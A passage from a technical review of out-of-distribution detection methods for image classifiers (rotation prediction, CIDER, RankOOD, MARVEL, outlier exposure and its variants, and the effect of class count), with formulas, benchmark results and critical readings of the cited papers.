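If a network's features encode only colour, as in the example of tomatoes and cucumbers, one remedy is to add a second task that the network can't solve from colour alone. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) train the network on each image rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. A second output layer, attached to the same penultimate features, predicts the angle, and training adds the loss for this task to the classification loss. The task is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no human labels, because the program that rotates the image also records the angle. A network may be able to identify a zebra from its stripes alone, but it needs some information about shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down.

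The detector combines the two outputs:

$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = \text{KL}\big[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} -\log p_{\text{rot}}\big(r \mid R_r(x)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the class probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, so it is high for confident predictions. The second is the average loss for predicting each angle $r$ from the rotated image $R_r(x)$, and it should be higher for unknown inputs. (The paper prints a plus sign between them, but the rotation loss has to be subtracted because the first term should be lower for unknown inputs.) Scoring an image takes four passes through the network, one for each angle.

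On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eight kinds of outlier rose from 91.4% with MSP to 96.2%. FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 2.7% on SVHN and from 45.4% to 8.9% on Textures, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% on CIFAR-100, whose images are most like the training images.

The method may work poorly for objects with no natural orientation, such as a ball, a flower seen from above or a cell under a microscope. If a known object looks identical at all four angles, even a perfectly trained network can only give each angle a probability of 25%, for a rotation loss of $\log 4$, or 1.39. An unknown street scene with the sky at the top could have a loss near zero and so be scored as more familiar than the known object. This may partly explain why gains were also modest on the two scene datasets, where FPR95 fell from 46.0% to 38.4% (Places365) and from 39.5% to 28.7% (LSUN). A medical or satellite classifier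 whose images have no fixed "up" would need a different second task.

### CIDER

CIDER shapes the features directly. A small additional network turns the penultimate features into a vector of 128 numbers, which is then scaled to length one. The result, $v$, is a point on a sphere. Each class has a prototype $\mu_c$, a running average of its training vectors that is also scaled to length one. Ming and colleagues train with two losses:

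$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{v_i^\top \mu_{y_i}/T}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{v_i^\top \mu_c/T}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne c} e^{\mu_c^\top \mu_j/T}$$

The compactness loss pulls the vector for each of the $N$ training images towards the prototype of that image's class. It is cross-entropy with cosines as logits. Every vector has length one, so the network can't reduce the loss by making the vectors longer. The dispersion loss is high when prototypes point in similar directions, so minimising it pushes the classes apart.

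The argument for dispersion is that unknown inputs tend to lie between the known classes, as a fox might lie between cat and dog. On CIFAR-10, prototypes were on average 67° apart with ordinary training and 88° apart with CIDER. (The largest average possible with ten classes is about 96°.) A fox halfway between two prototypes that far apart would be 34° from each with ordinary training and 44° with CIDER. Known images were on average 25° from their own prototypes with ordinary training and 21° with CIDER. The fox would therefore be farther from the prototypes than an average known image is from its own, by about 9° with ordinary training and about 22° with CIDER.

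This argument fails if the unknown class overlaps a known one in feature space. If a wolf has the same features as a dog, moving "dog" away from "cat" moves the wolf as well. Dispersion can also hurt detection on some datasets. For models trained on CIFAR-100, adding it to the compactness loss raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%, mostly because AUROC on LSUN rose from 85.8% to 96.3%. AUROC fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on Places365 and fell slightly on iSUN.

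Assigning labels after CIDER training requires a separate linear classifier. For the OOD score, Ming and colleagues use nearest neighbours by default, which gave an average FPR95 of 46.9% on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance gave a slightly better 44.4% on the same network. When the network was trained with an earlier loss that also groups images by class, nearest neighbours gave 60.2%, so most of the improvement comes from CIDER's training.

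### Training the order of the classes

RankOOD (Denipitiyage and colleagues, November 2025) uses the order of the logits below the top one. A picture of a dog usually gets a higher logit for "cat" than for "truck", but an unknown input that the model classifies as "dog" may not follow that pattern.

The method first trains an ordinary classifier and records, for each predicted class, how often every other class appears in each position. It then chooses one typical order per class, by finding the assignment of classes to positions with the highest total frequency. A new round of training combines cross-entropy with a loss based on the probability of the whole order $\pi$:

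$$P(\pi \mid z) = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{e^{z_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{m-1} e^{z_{\pi_j}}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of positions trained. Each factor is the probability of choosing the right class for a position from the classes not yet placed. Suppose the correct order for the class "dog" is dog, cat, truck. Two dog images, one with logits of 5, 2 and −1 for these classes and the other with 5, −1 and 2, both have a top probability of 95% and so the same cross-entropy. The probability of the correct order is 91% for the first image and 5% for the second.

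Once the order is right, larger logits lower this loss too. On CIFAR-100, for images assigned to one example class, the average logit ranged from 54 in the first position to −58 in the last, while the logits of OOD images stayed near zero. LogitNorm reduces the logits and RankOOD enlarges them, but both increase the difference between known and unknown inputs. This again suggests that the size of the logits alone isn't the problem.

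RankOOD has its own score, which compares the logit in each position with a typical value for the predicted class and penalises departures from the expected order. Training needs no outliers, but Denipitiyage and colleagues fit the score's position weights on validation data that include OOD images. A user without such images can choose a simpler score, such as MSP, the maximum logit or energy. All three worked better on the RankOOD network than on an ordinary one, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training.

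On ImageNet-200, RankOOD had a near-OOD FPR95 of 50.1%, the lowest among the methods compared. The original OE method, which trains on real outliers, had 52.3%. The "4.3%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative and amounts to 2.3 percentage points. Averaged over the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 benchmarks, OE did much better, with 34.3% against RankOOD's 44.8%. RankOOD is least convincing for an unknown class that closely resembles a known one. A model that labels a leopard "tiger" would probably also rank "lion" high and "truck" low, as it would for a real tiger.

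### When some classes are rare

The methods described so far were designed and tested mainly on datasets with equal numbers of images per class. In medicine, a few conditions often account for most of the images. A network learns rare classes poorly and predicts them with low confidence, so a detector can easily flag a rare known disease as unknown.

*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) addresses class imbalance with three classifiers that share the same features. One trains normally. The other two add a margin to the loss, so that when an image belongs to a rare class, the score for that class must exceed the scores for common classes by more. If a common class has 50 times as many images as a rare one, the margin is $\log 50$, or about 3.9, for one classifier and twice that for the other. *MARVEL* then averages the class probabilities from the three classifiers. Each classifier also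 models how tightly the features of a class cluster around their average direction, which allows curved boundaries between classes.

MARVEL is an outlier-exposure method because it trains on everyday photographs from 100 ImageNet classes as well as medical images. Each of its three classifiers has an extra "outlier" class for these photographs, and a fourth classifier learns only to separate outliers from medical images. The OOD score combines the outlier probabilities from all four classifiers, so MARVEL needs no separate post-hoc detector.

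Anudeep and Sundaresan tested it on three medical datasets in which the most common class had 50 times as many training images as the rarest. The averages below cover five kinds of OOD data: diseases or tissues left out of training, two sets of other medical images, corrupted images and everyday photographs.

| Known images | AUROC, classes left out | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | Lowest average FPR95 of an earlier method |
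|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 59.9% | 91.1% | 21.1% | 29.6% |
| Skin lesions | 54.0% | 87.2% | 32.9% | 45.3% |
| Colon tissue | 69.2% | 90.5% | 36.5% | 52.1% |

MARVEL had the best averages on all three datasets, and also the highest accuracy when every known class counts equally. On colon tissue, it reduced FPR95 by 15.6 points compared with the best earlier method. The 36.9-point reduction in the abstract is a comparison with a weaker method. The averages obscure poor results on diseases and tissues left out of training, where AUROC was only 54% to 69%. These cases matter most to a clinician looking for something new. The near-perfect results on everyday photographs are less impressive because MARVEL had trained on everyday photographs as outliers.

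Much of the detection performance depends on those outliers. When Anudeep and Sundaresan removed the fourth classifier, average AUROC fell by 9 to 11 points on each dataset, even though the other three still had their outlier class.

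## What must the training outliers be like for outlier exposure to work?

Like MARVEL, every method in the outlier-exposure family depends on its training outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the method known as OE, which most later ones modify. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

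The first term is cross-entropy on labelled ID images. The second is cross-entropy with a target that gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

Suppose a network with 10 classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The penalty is $(0.094 + 9 \times 4.605)/10$, or 4.15. It would reach its minimum of $\log 10$, or 2.30, if all ten probabilities were 0.1. Each training step changes logit $k$ in proportion to $1/K - p_k$, so here it lowers the top logit nine times as much as it raises each of the others. After training, the detector can use MSP as its score.

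It helps to work out what a perfectly flexible network would learn from this loss. Take an image $x$ whose correct label is certain, and let $r(x)$ be the ratio of how common such images are among the training outliers to how common they are among the ID images. The loss is lowest when the top probability is

$$p_{\max}(x) = \frac{1+\lambda r(x)/K}{1+\lambda r(x)}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and 10 classes, this is 100% for an image found only in the ID data, 70% for one equally common in both sets, 25% for one ten times as common among the outliers, and 10% for one found only there. MSP therefore measures how ID images differ from these particular outliers. The loss doesn't determine the prediction for an input unlike anything in either set, so these methods have to assume that their training carries over to different outliers.

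### What the first experiments found

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, and tested them on outliers from datasets not used in training. The training outliers were small web photographs (80 Million Tiny Images), photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet classes, or sentences from Wikipedia.

| Known data | Training outliers | AUROC of MSP before OE | AUROC of MSP after OE |
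|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | Web photographs | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Web photographs | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Web photographs | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet photographs | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 scenes | ImageNet photographs | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Movie reviews | Wikipedia | 61.6% | 89.3% |

These are large gains, and some came from outliers that looked nothing like the test data. The house-number classifier was trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers, yet its AUROC on a set of icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

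Other choices of outlier worked badly. A network trained with noised images as outliers memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Using a generative network to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of the web photographs made almost no difference. But a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% with outliers from 30. Going from 30 to 50 classes added only 0.2 points.

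The outliers also had to be similar enough to the ID data that the network couldn't separate the two with a trivial cue. In the text experiments, preprocessing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the known text improved detection significantly. Even an outlier set with thousands of topics can be of little use if the network can recognize every example by its formatting.

### Changing the loss

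In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) divide the later variants of outlier exposure into those that improve the outliers and those that change the loss.

One reason to change the loss is that OE's penalty, like ordinary cross-entropy, ignores the overall level of the logits, which the energy score uses. Liu and colleagues also proposed training the energy score directly, with two margins. In terms of the score $S$, which should be high for known inputs, the penalty is

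$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, s_{\text{in}} - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, S(x') - s_{\text{out}})^2\big]$$

With margins of 8 and 3, for example, a known image scoring 9 adds nothing to the penalty and an outlier scoring 5 adds 4. An outlier scoring below 3 also adds nothing.

Another option is to give the classifier an extra "unknown" class and label every training outlier with it. The OOD score is low when the probability of that class is high. This method is simple, but it treats bicycles, clouds and wallpaper as one category, and an unfamiliar input may not resemble any of them.

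*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared these losses on photographs of apple leaves. The five classes were four diseases and healthy leaves. The outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers. All the networks began with weights trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Balanced ID accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
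|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100% |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| OE | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy margins | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 21.2% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it had labelled outliers. But OE and the energy margins also used the same 1,600 images as known outliers. The extra-class network started again from the ImageNet weights and learned a separate yes/no output for each class, while the OE network started from the finished leaf classifier and trained at a much lower learning rate. Yes/no outputs alone nearly doubled the AUROC on flowers, even with no outliers in training. The comparison therefore can't show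 how much of the result comes from the extra class.

The task probably helped too. Every known image shows an apple leaf, so a single boundary between apple leaves and everything else is enough, which wouldn't be true of a classifier for dogs, ships and trucks. (The baseline is also uncertain, since the paper gives its AUROC on flowers as 41.5% in one place and 58% in another.)

Results with an extra class are weaker when the classes are more varied. Hendrycks and colleagues found an extra class less effective than uniform targets. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared OE with OCL, a more recent method that uses an extra class. On CIFAR-100, OCL had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.9% and a far-OOD AUROC of 83.7%, against 88.3% and 81.4% for OE. An extra class seems reasonable, but the near-perfect results on leaves are unlikely to be typical.

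RecOE, the method of Shen and colleagues, works on the penultimate features instead of the outputs. It learns one small set of directions that captures how ID features vary and another that captures how outlier features vary. For a new input, the detector rebuilds the features from each set and measures what is missing:

$$S(x) = E_{\text{outlier}}(x) - E_{\text{ID}}(x)$$

Here $E$ is the squared reconstruction error. A known input should have a small ID error and a large outlier error, and therefore a high score. An input unlike either kind of training data may have large errors in both, so its score may be near zero. The detector can still flag it if nearly all known inputs score well above zero, which makes the method a little less dependent on the test outliers resembling the training ones.

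### Choosing harder outliers, or making them

Most images in a large outlier collection soon become uninformative. Once the network gives an outlier nearly equal probabilities, $p_k - 1/K$ is close to zero for every class and the image barely changes the weights. POEM, a method from 2022, therefore searches the collection for outliers near the boundary with the ID data. It keeps a probabilistic estimate of where the boundary lies, samples a boundary from it, and trains on the outliers closest to that boundary. Sampling a new boundary each time keeps the selection from settling too early on one kind of outlier.

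Training on harder outliers can improve detection on some test sets and worsen it on others. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test sets but got slightly worse on images such as noise. Both effects can be larger with DAL, the method from *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which trains on the hardest outliers it can find within a set distance of the collected ones. In Wan and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, DAL raised the AUROC on SVHN from OE's 84.4% to 97.1% but lowered it on MNIST's handwritten digits from 80.7% to 67.9%.

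Synthetic outliers remove the need to collect real ones. VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws samples from it and keeps the least likely ones as outliers. NPOS, which doesn't assume a Gaussian, finds training examples far from their neighbours, generates new points around them and keeps those farthest from the ID data. Both methods place outliers just outside the known classes in feature space. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 80.9% for VOS, the same as for the energy score on an ordinary network. VOS did better on far-OOD data, with 81.3% against 79.8%.

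ASCOOD, the method in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, creates outliers by editing the training images. It uses gradients to find the pixels that most affect the predicted class, then shuffles those pixels or changes their values. This is meant to destroy the object but leave its surroundings intact, so that the network can't use a familiar background as evidence of a known class. Across five far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, ASCOOD averaged 91.4% AUROC, compared with 86.8% for OE trained on real photographs. ASCOOD used SCALE, a strong post-hoc detector, to score the images, which may explain some of its advantage.

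The best kind of edit depended on the test outliers. For a classifier of car models tested on models left out of training, adding the gradient to the image gave an AUROC of 91.9%, compared with 85.4% for shuffling pixels. On CIFAR-100 against far-OOD data, shuffling did better, with 91.4% compared with 88.3%. A subtly altered car resembles an unfamiliar model of car, while a scrambled patch probably has more in common with digits and textures. Choosing how to make synthetic outliers therefore still requires a guess about what the test outliers will be like.

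### Does the training carry over?

OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark is a good test of the family's central assumption. Zhang and colleagues trained OE on TIN-597, which shares no classes with the test sets. OE had the best near-OOD AUROC of any method, 88.30%, which they attribute to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD data, OE reached only 81.41%, and several methods that used no outliers did better, including relative Mahalanobis distance (82.92%) and Generalized ODIN (85.67%).

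Wan and colleagues' separate figures for each test set strongly support this. MixOE, in the third column, blends each outlier with an ID image before training on it.

| Test outliers | OE | MixOE | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 99.9% | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 76.7% | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| MNIST (far) | 80.7% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| SVHN (far) | 84.4% | 72.3% | 84.2% |
| Textures (far) | 82.2% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
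| Places365 (far) | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.3% |

The near-OOD figure of 88.30% is the average of an almost perfect result on Tiny ImageNet and a mediocre one on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, OE did worse than VOS, which used no real outliers.

Removing shared classes didn't make the Tiny ImageNet test independent of the training. One likely reason is that TIN-597 also comes from ImageNet. A network could learn to recognise the look of a shrunken ImageNet photograph. This cue would separate Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-100 perfectly but be useless on CIFAR-10. The MixOE results fit this explanation, because blending the outliers with ID images would weaken the cue, and MixOE lost 16 points on Tiny ImageNet while gaining slightly on CIFAR-10.

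The weak far-OOD result is less certain because it depends on the set-up. The 81.4% comes from a ResNet-18 scored with MSP. Scoring OE-trained ResNet-18s with energy gave 84.1%, and a WideResNet scored with MSP gave 88.9%. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* trained OE from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, and its results on the same four far-OOD sets average 86.7%. OE also transferred well on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues found that it raised far-OOD AUROC from MSP's 90.7% to 96.0%.

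Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the same problem directly for detectors fitted to outliers. They left the classifiers unchanged and fitted small models that combine a network's features or distances into an OOD score. In one test, they fitted the model on half of an OOD dataset and evaluated it on the other half. In the other, they fitted it on all but one of the benchmark's OOD datasets and evaluated it on the one left out. They used 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

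| What the model was fitted on | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed score) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary statistics | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All penultimate features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting a linear model to all the features seemed to gain 9.8 points, but the gain fell to 2.5 points with different outliers. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1. The usual check is to test on new images from the same outlier dataset, which would not have revealed either drop.

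The explanation is geometric. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average ID features to the average features of OOD dataset $t$. A linear model fitted on that dataset looks along $\Delta_t$, while a model fitted on the other datasets looks along their average displacement, at an angle $\theta_t$ to it. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the separation lost is

$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

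Across all features of the ImageNet networks, the average length was about 3.55 and the average cosine was 0.49. If the scores are normally distributed, those averages imply an AUROC of 99.4% on the same dataset and 89.1% on a new one, close to what Lee and Kang measured.

The loss was largest when the model had information about which known class an input was near. Lee and Kang fitted one model on an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another on the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the two tests was 16.8 points with the fixed order and 6.8 with sorting. With the fixed order, a model can learn, for instance, that the outliers tend to fall near "sea" and "cloud", which is little help in detecting the next set of outliers. The number of parameters had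 a much smaller effect.

None of these models retrained the classifier, so the study applies to OE only by analogy. The two cases are fairly similar, though, because OE also learns from outliers and can adjust every weight to whatever distinguishes them. Lee and Kang also found that the gap kept shrinking as they added outlier datasets. This agrees with the 2018 finding about variety and suggests that collecting outliers from several sources is better than taking more from one.

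In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can approach the best possible detector as its training data grows if the unknown inputs may follow any distribution. They also gave conditions under which learning is possible for restricted sets of distributions. The main difficulty is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose 1% of known images look like blurry silhouettes. If unknown inputs never look like that, the best detector accepts silhouettes. If most unknown inputs do, it should flag them, even though this causes some false alarms. The ID data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which detector is better.

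The learner in those theorems is given only ID examples, so the results apply most directly to post-hoc and confidence-enhancement methods. Training outliers add information about the silhouettes, but it is the right information only if silhouettes are about as common among the training outliers as among the unknown inputs met later. Lee and Kang cite the work to support the claim that there is no general theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted against one OOD distribution will work on another. The theorems don't rule out success on the restricted range of outliers that a particular system meets, which has to be tested empirically.

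### Known images among the outliers

A large collection of outliers will usually contain some images of known classes. Suppose 10% of the outliers are really ID images, spread over ten equally common classes in the usual proportions. Then $r=0.1$ for every known image, and by the formula above its ideal top probability falls from 100% to 95.7%. Outliers that resemble no known class stay at 10%, so detection hardly suffers.

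Stray images do more harm if they all belong to one class. For that class $r=1$, and the top probability falls to 70% while the other nine classes stay at 100%. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would then reject half of that class's images and none from the other nine. This might happen with a collection gathered for a wildlife classifier if the people filtering it forgot one common species.

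The 2018 experiments probably included some contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from the web photographs, but that would leave other pictures of cats and trucks. OE still worked well, as the calculation for evenly spread contamination would suggest.

Synthetic outliers can also be contaminated if the edits are too small to remove the known object. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports an example with a classifier of land birds and water birds, tested on landscapes without birds. The AUROC was 96.3% at an edit strength of 30 and 90.6% at a strength of 10. At very low strengths, the synthetic outliers overlapped heavily with real birds in feature space.

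WOODS is designed for contaminated data, such as the unlabelled inputs that a system collects after deployment. If a share $\pi$ of them is OOD, the detector's acceptance rates satisfy

$$A_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\pi)\,A_{\text{ID}} + \pi\,A_{\text{OOD}}$$

WOODS minimises the acceptance rate on the mixed data while requiring the detector to accept nearly all the labelled ID images and the classifier to stay accurate. Because $A_{\text{ID}}$ can't fall much, $A_{\text{mixed}}$ can only be reduced by rejecting more OOD inputs. If half the mixture is OOD and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, accepting 60% of the mixture means accepting 25% of the OOD inputs. WOODS doesn't need to identify individual outliers, but it does need the ID images in the mixture to resemble the labelled ones. If the deployed camera produces darker pictures, WOODS can lower its loss by rejecting dark pictures of known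 classes. SCONE, an extension, adds an energy margin to discourage this.

Shah tried WOODS on the leaf classifier with 1,505 unlabelled leaf images mixed into the 1,600 outliers. Its AUROC was 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers, which is 6 to 10 points below OE with clean outliers but well above MSP. At first, the weight on one constraint grew without limit during training and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap that weight, loosen the limit on false alarms from 5% to 10% and slow the updates that enforce the constraints.

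### Are uniform targets a mistake?

OE gives every outlier the same target, which is equal probability for each class. Wan and colleagues object that a school bus looks much more like a truck than a cat, and that this target erases the relation. They call the result over-softening and argue that it reduces the separation between known and unknown inputs.

Their main theorem concerns $\Delta$, the average MSP of ID inputs minus the average MSP of outliers. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ be the average gaps between the top two logits for ID inputs and outliers, and $\nu_o^2$ the variance of that gap for outliers. Then

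$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu_o}} - \frac{(K-1)e^{-\mu_o}}{2\big(1+(K-1)e^{-\mu_o}\big)^2}\,\nu_o^2 + R$$

where $R$ collects the remaining terms. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which shrinking the outliers' gap $\mu_o$ helps at first and then hurts.

The formula doesn't show that separation falls as $\mu_o$ falls. The proof assumes that $\mu_o$ is at most $\log(K-1)$, and in that range both subtracted terms shrink as $\mu_o$ falls, so the bound rises. With 10 classes and a variance of 1, reducing $\mu_o$ from 2 to 1 cuts the total of the subtracted terms from 0.57 to 0.32. Even if the bound fell, the actual separation might not, because it is only an upper bound. The proof also has a gap, because at one step it replaces a term with a larger one where the inequality needs a smaller one, and assigns the difference to $R$.

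A simpler objection to the theorem's interpretation is that uniform targets are the best possible on the training outliers when measured by top probability, since no prediction has a lower top probability than the uniform one. If uniform targets do harm, it must be to ID inputs or to different outliers, and the theorem covers neither. A second theorem shows that softer targets shrink the gap less at each training step, but this doesn't show that detection improves.

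The proposed method, AOE, may still work for other reasons. It divides the network's logits for an outlier by a learned temperature $T$ and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. For logits of 4, 2 and 0 for truck, dog and cat, the network's probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. With $T=2$, the target is 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which is less confident but still favours "truck". The loss also pulls the target towards uniform. Both parts of the loss reach their minimum only when all the logits are equal, so AOE has the same optimum as OE but approaches it more gently.

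On CIFAR-100, AOE raised the far-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 86.0% and left the near-OOD AUROC at 88.3%. Most of the improvement came from SVHN, where AUROC rose from 84.4% to 95.8%. The improvement was much smaller on other architectures, at 0.8 points for a WideResNet and 0.9 for a DenseNet. AOE also did somewhat better than OE on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200.

An experiment with random targets casts doubt on this explanation. Wan and colleagues trained another network on randomly chosen soft labels, which carry no information about whether a bus resembles a truck. It reached a far-OOD AUROC of 84.1%, achieving more than half of AOE's gain over OE. Results varied by about two points between runs, so the share is uncertain, but much of the benefit may come simply from not pushing every outlier towards the same target. Wan and colleagues also note that AOE's targets become nearly uniform when the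 outliers are far from all the known classes, so AOE then differs little from OE. AOE also did not help on the hardest test for CIFAR-100, detecting CIFAR-10 images, where its AUROC was 76.8% and OE's was 76.7%.

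## Why can detection get harder as classes are added?

The number of known classes can affect detection as much as the choice of method does. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class, and used MSP, the top softmax probability, as the detection score. The OOD images were the same each time and came from iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (natural scenes), and Textures. The average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

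Some of this rise probably comes from the ID images. A random 50 classes might include a few breeds of dog, while the full thousand include more than a hundred, so the classifier will split its probability between similar classes on more images. FPR95 is sensitive to such images because the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images determine the threshold. If 6% of ID images have a top probability of 50% or less, the threshold can't be above 50%, and the detector accepts every OOD image that scores above 50%.

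The OOD images may also score higher when there are more classes for them to resemble. For example, the SUN outliers include ponds. A classifier of 50 animals and tools has no class much like a pond, but the full ImageNet list includes "lakeside".

### Two ways to add classes

At 700 images per class, going from 50 to 1,000 classes also increases the training set from 35,000 to 700,000 images. Huang and Li therefore ran a second version that kept the total at 35,000 images for any number of classes. The two versions are the same at 50 classes.

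| Design | Images per class, 50 classes | Images per class, 1,000 classes | Rise in MSP's FPR95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number per class | 700 | 700 | 42.3 points |
| Fixed total | 700 | 35 | 56.7 points |

Neither design changes the number of classes alone, because adding classes must also change the total number of images, the number per class, or both. But the first design rules out a shortage of images as the main cause, because detection got much worse even though every class kept its 700 images. The shortage in the second design added about 14 points. Going above 700 images per class made almost no difference, with MSP's average FPR95 at 76.96% on the full ImageNet training set.

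In both designs, the classes also become more alike as more are drawn from the same pool of 1,000, because each is more likely to have a similar class among the others. The experiment therefore can't show whether detection would be as hard with 1,000 very different classes as with 1,000 that include a hundred breeds of dog.

Another limitation is that Huang and Li started every network from one already trained on all of ImageNet-1K, and in their main experiments they retrained only its last layer. The "50-class" network therefore used features learned from all 1,000 classes. This helps isolate the effect of adding outputs, but a network trained from scratch on 50 classes might have poorer features and detect out-of-distribution images less well. The amount of training per image may also have differed. If the sweep used the paper's standard schedule of 20,000 steps with 512 images each, training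 went through the 35,000 images about 290 times and the 700,000 images about 15 times.

### Evenly spaced classes

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, offer a mathematical account of why more classes might hurt. In their model, the features of each known class form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Unknown inputs form a cloud of the same shape around the origin. Each of the $K$ class centres $\mu_k$ lies at distance $a$ from the origin, in a direction at right angles to all the others, so any two class centres are $\sqrt{2}\,a$ apart. The score adds up how close an input is to every class:

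$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\|x-\mu_k\|^2/2}$$

This sum is proportional to the probability density of the known data, so it is a natural score for this model. Morteza and Li propose its logarithm as a post-hoc detector called GEM.

To find the average score, take one term of the sum and an input from a cloud whose centre is at distance $\gamma$ from $\mu_k$. The average of that term is

$$2^{-d/2}\, e^{-\gamma^2/4}$$

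For a known input, $\gamma$ is 0 for its own class and $\sqrt{2}\,a$ for each of the other $K-1$ classes. For an unknown input, $\gamma$ is $a$ for all $K$ classes. Subtracting the unknown average from the known one, and leaving out the shared factor $2^{-d/2}$, gives

$$\text{gap} \propto 1 + (K-1)\,e^{-a^2/2} - K e^{-a^2/4}$$

An unknown input is closer to each class centre than a known input is to the centres of the other classes. Each added class therefore raises the average score of unknown inputs more than that of known inputs, which shrinks the gap between them. The gap reaches zero at $K = 1 + e^{a^2/4}$, which is about 56 classes for $a=4$ and about 8,100 for $a=6$.

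| Classes | Gap at $a=4$ | Gap at $a=6$ | Gap at $a=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 100 | −0.80 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | −16.98 | 0.877 | 1.000 |

Morteza and Li don't work out the averages explicitly, but substituting the values into their formula gives this one. They conclude that detection gets worse as $K$ grows because the gap shrinks.

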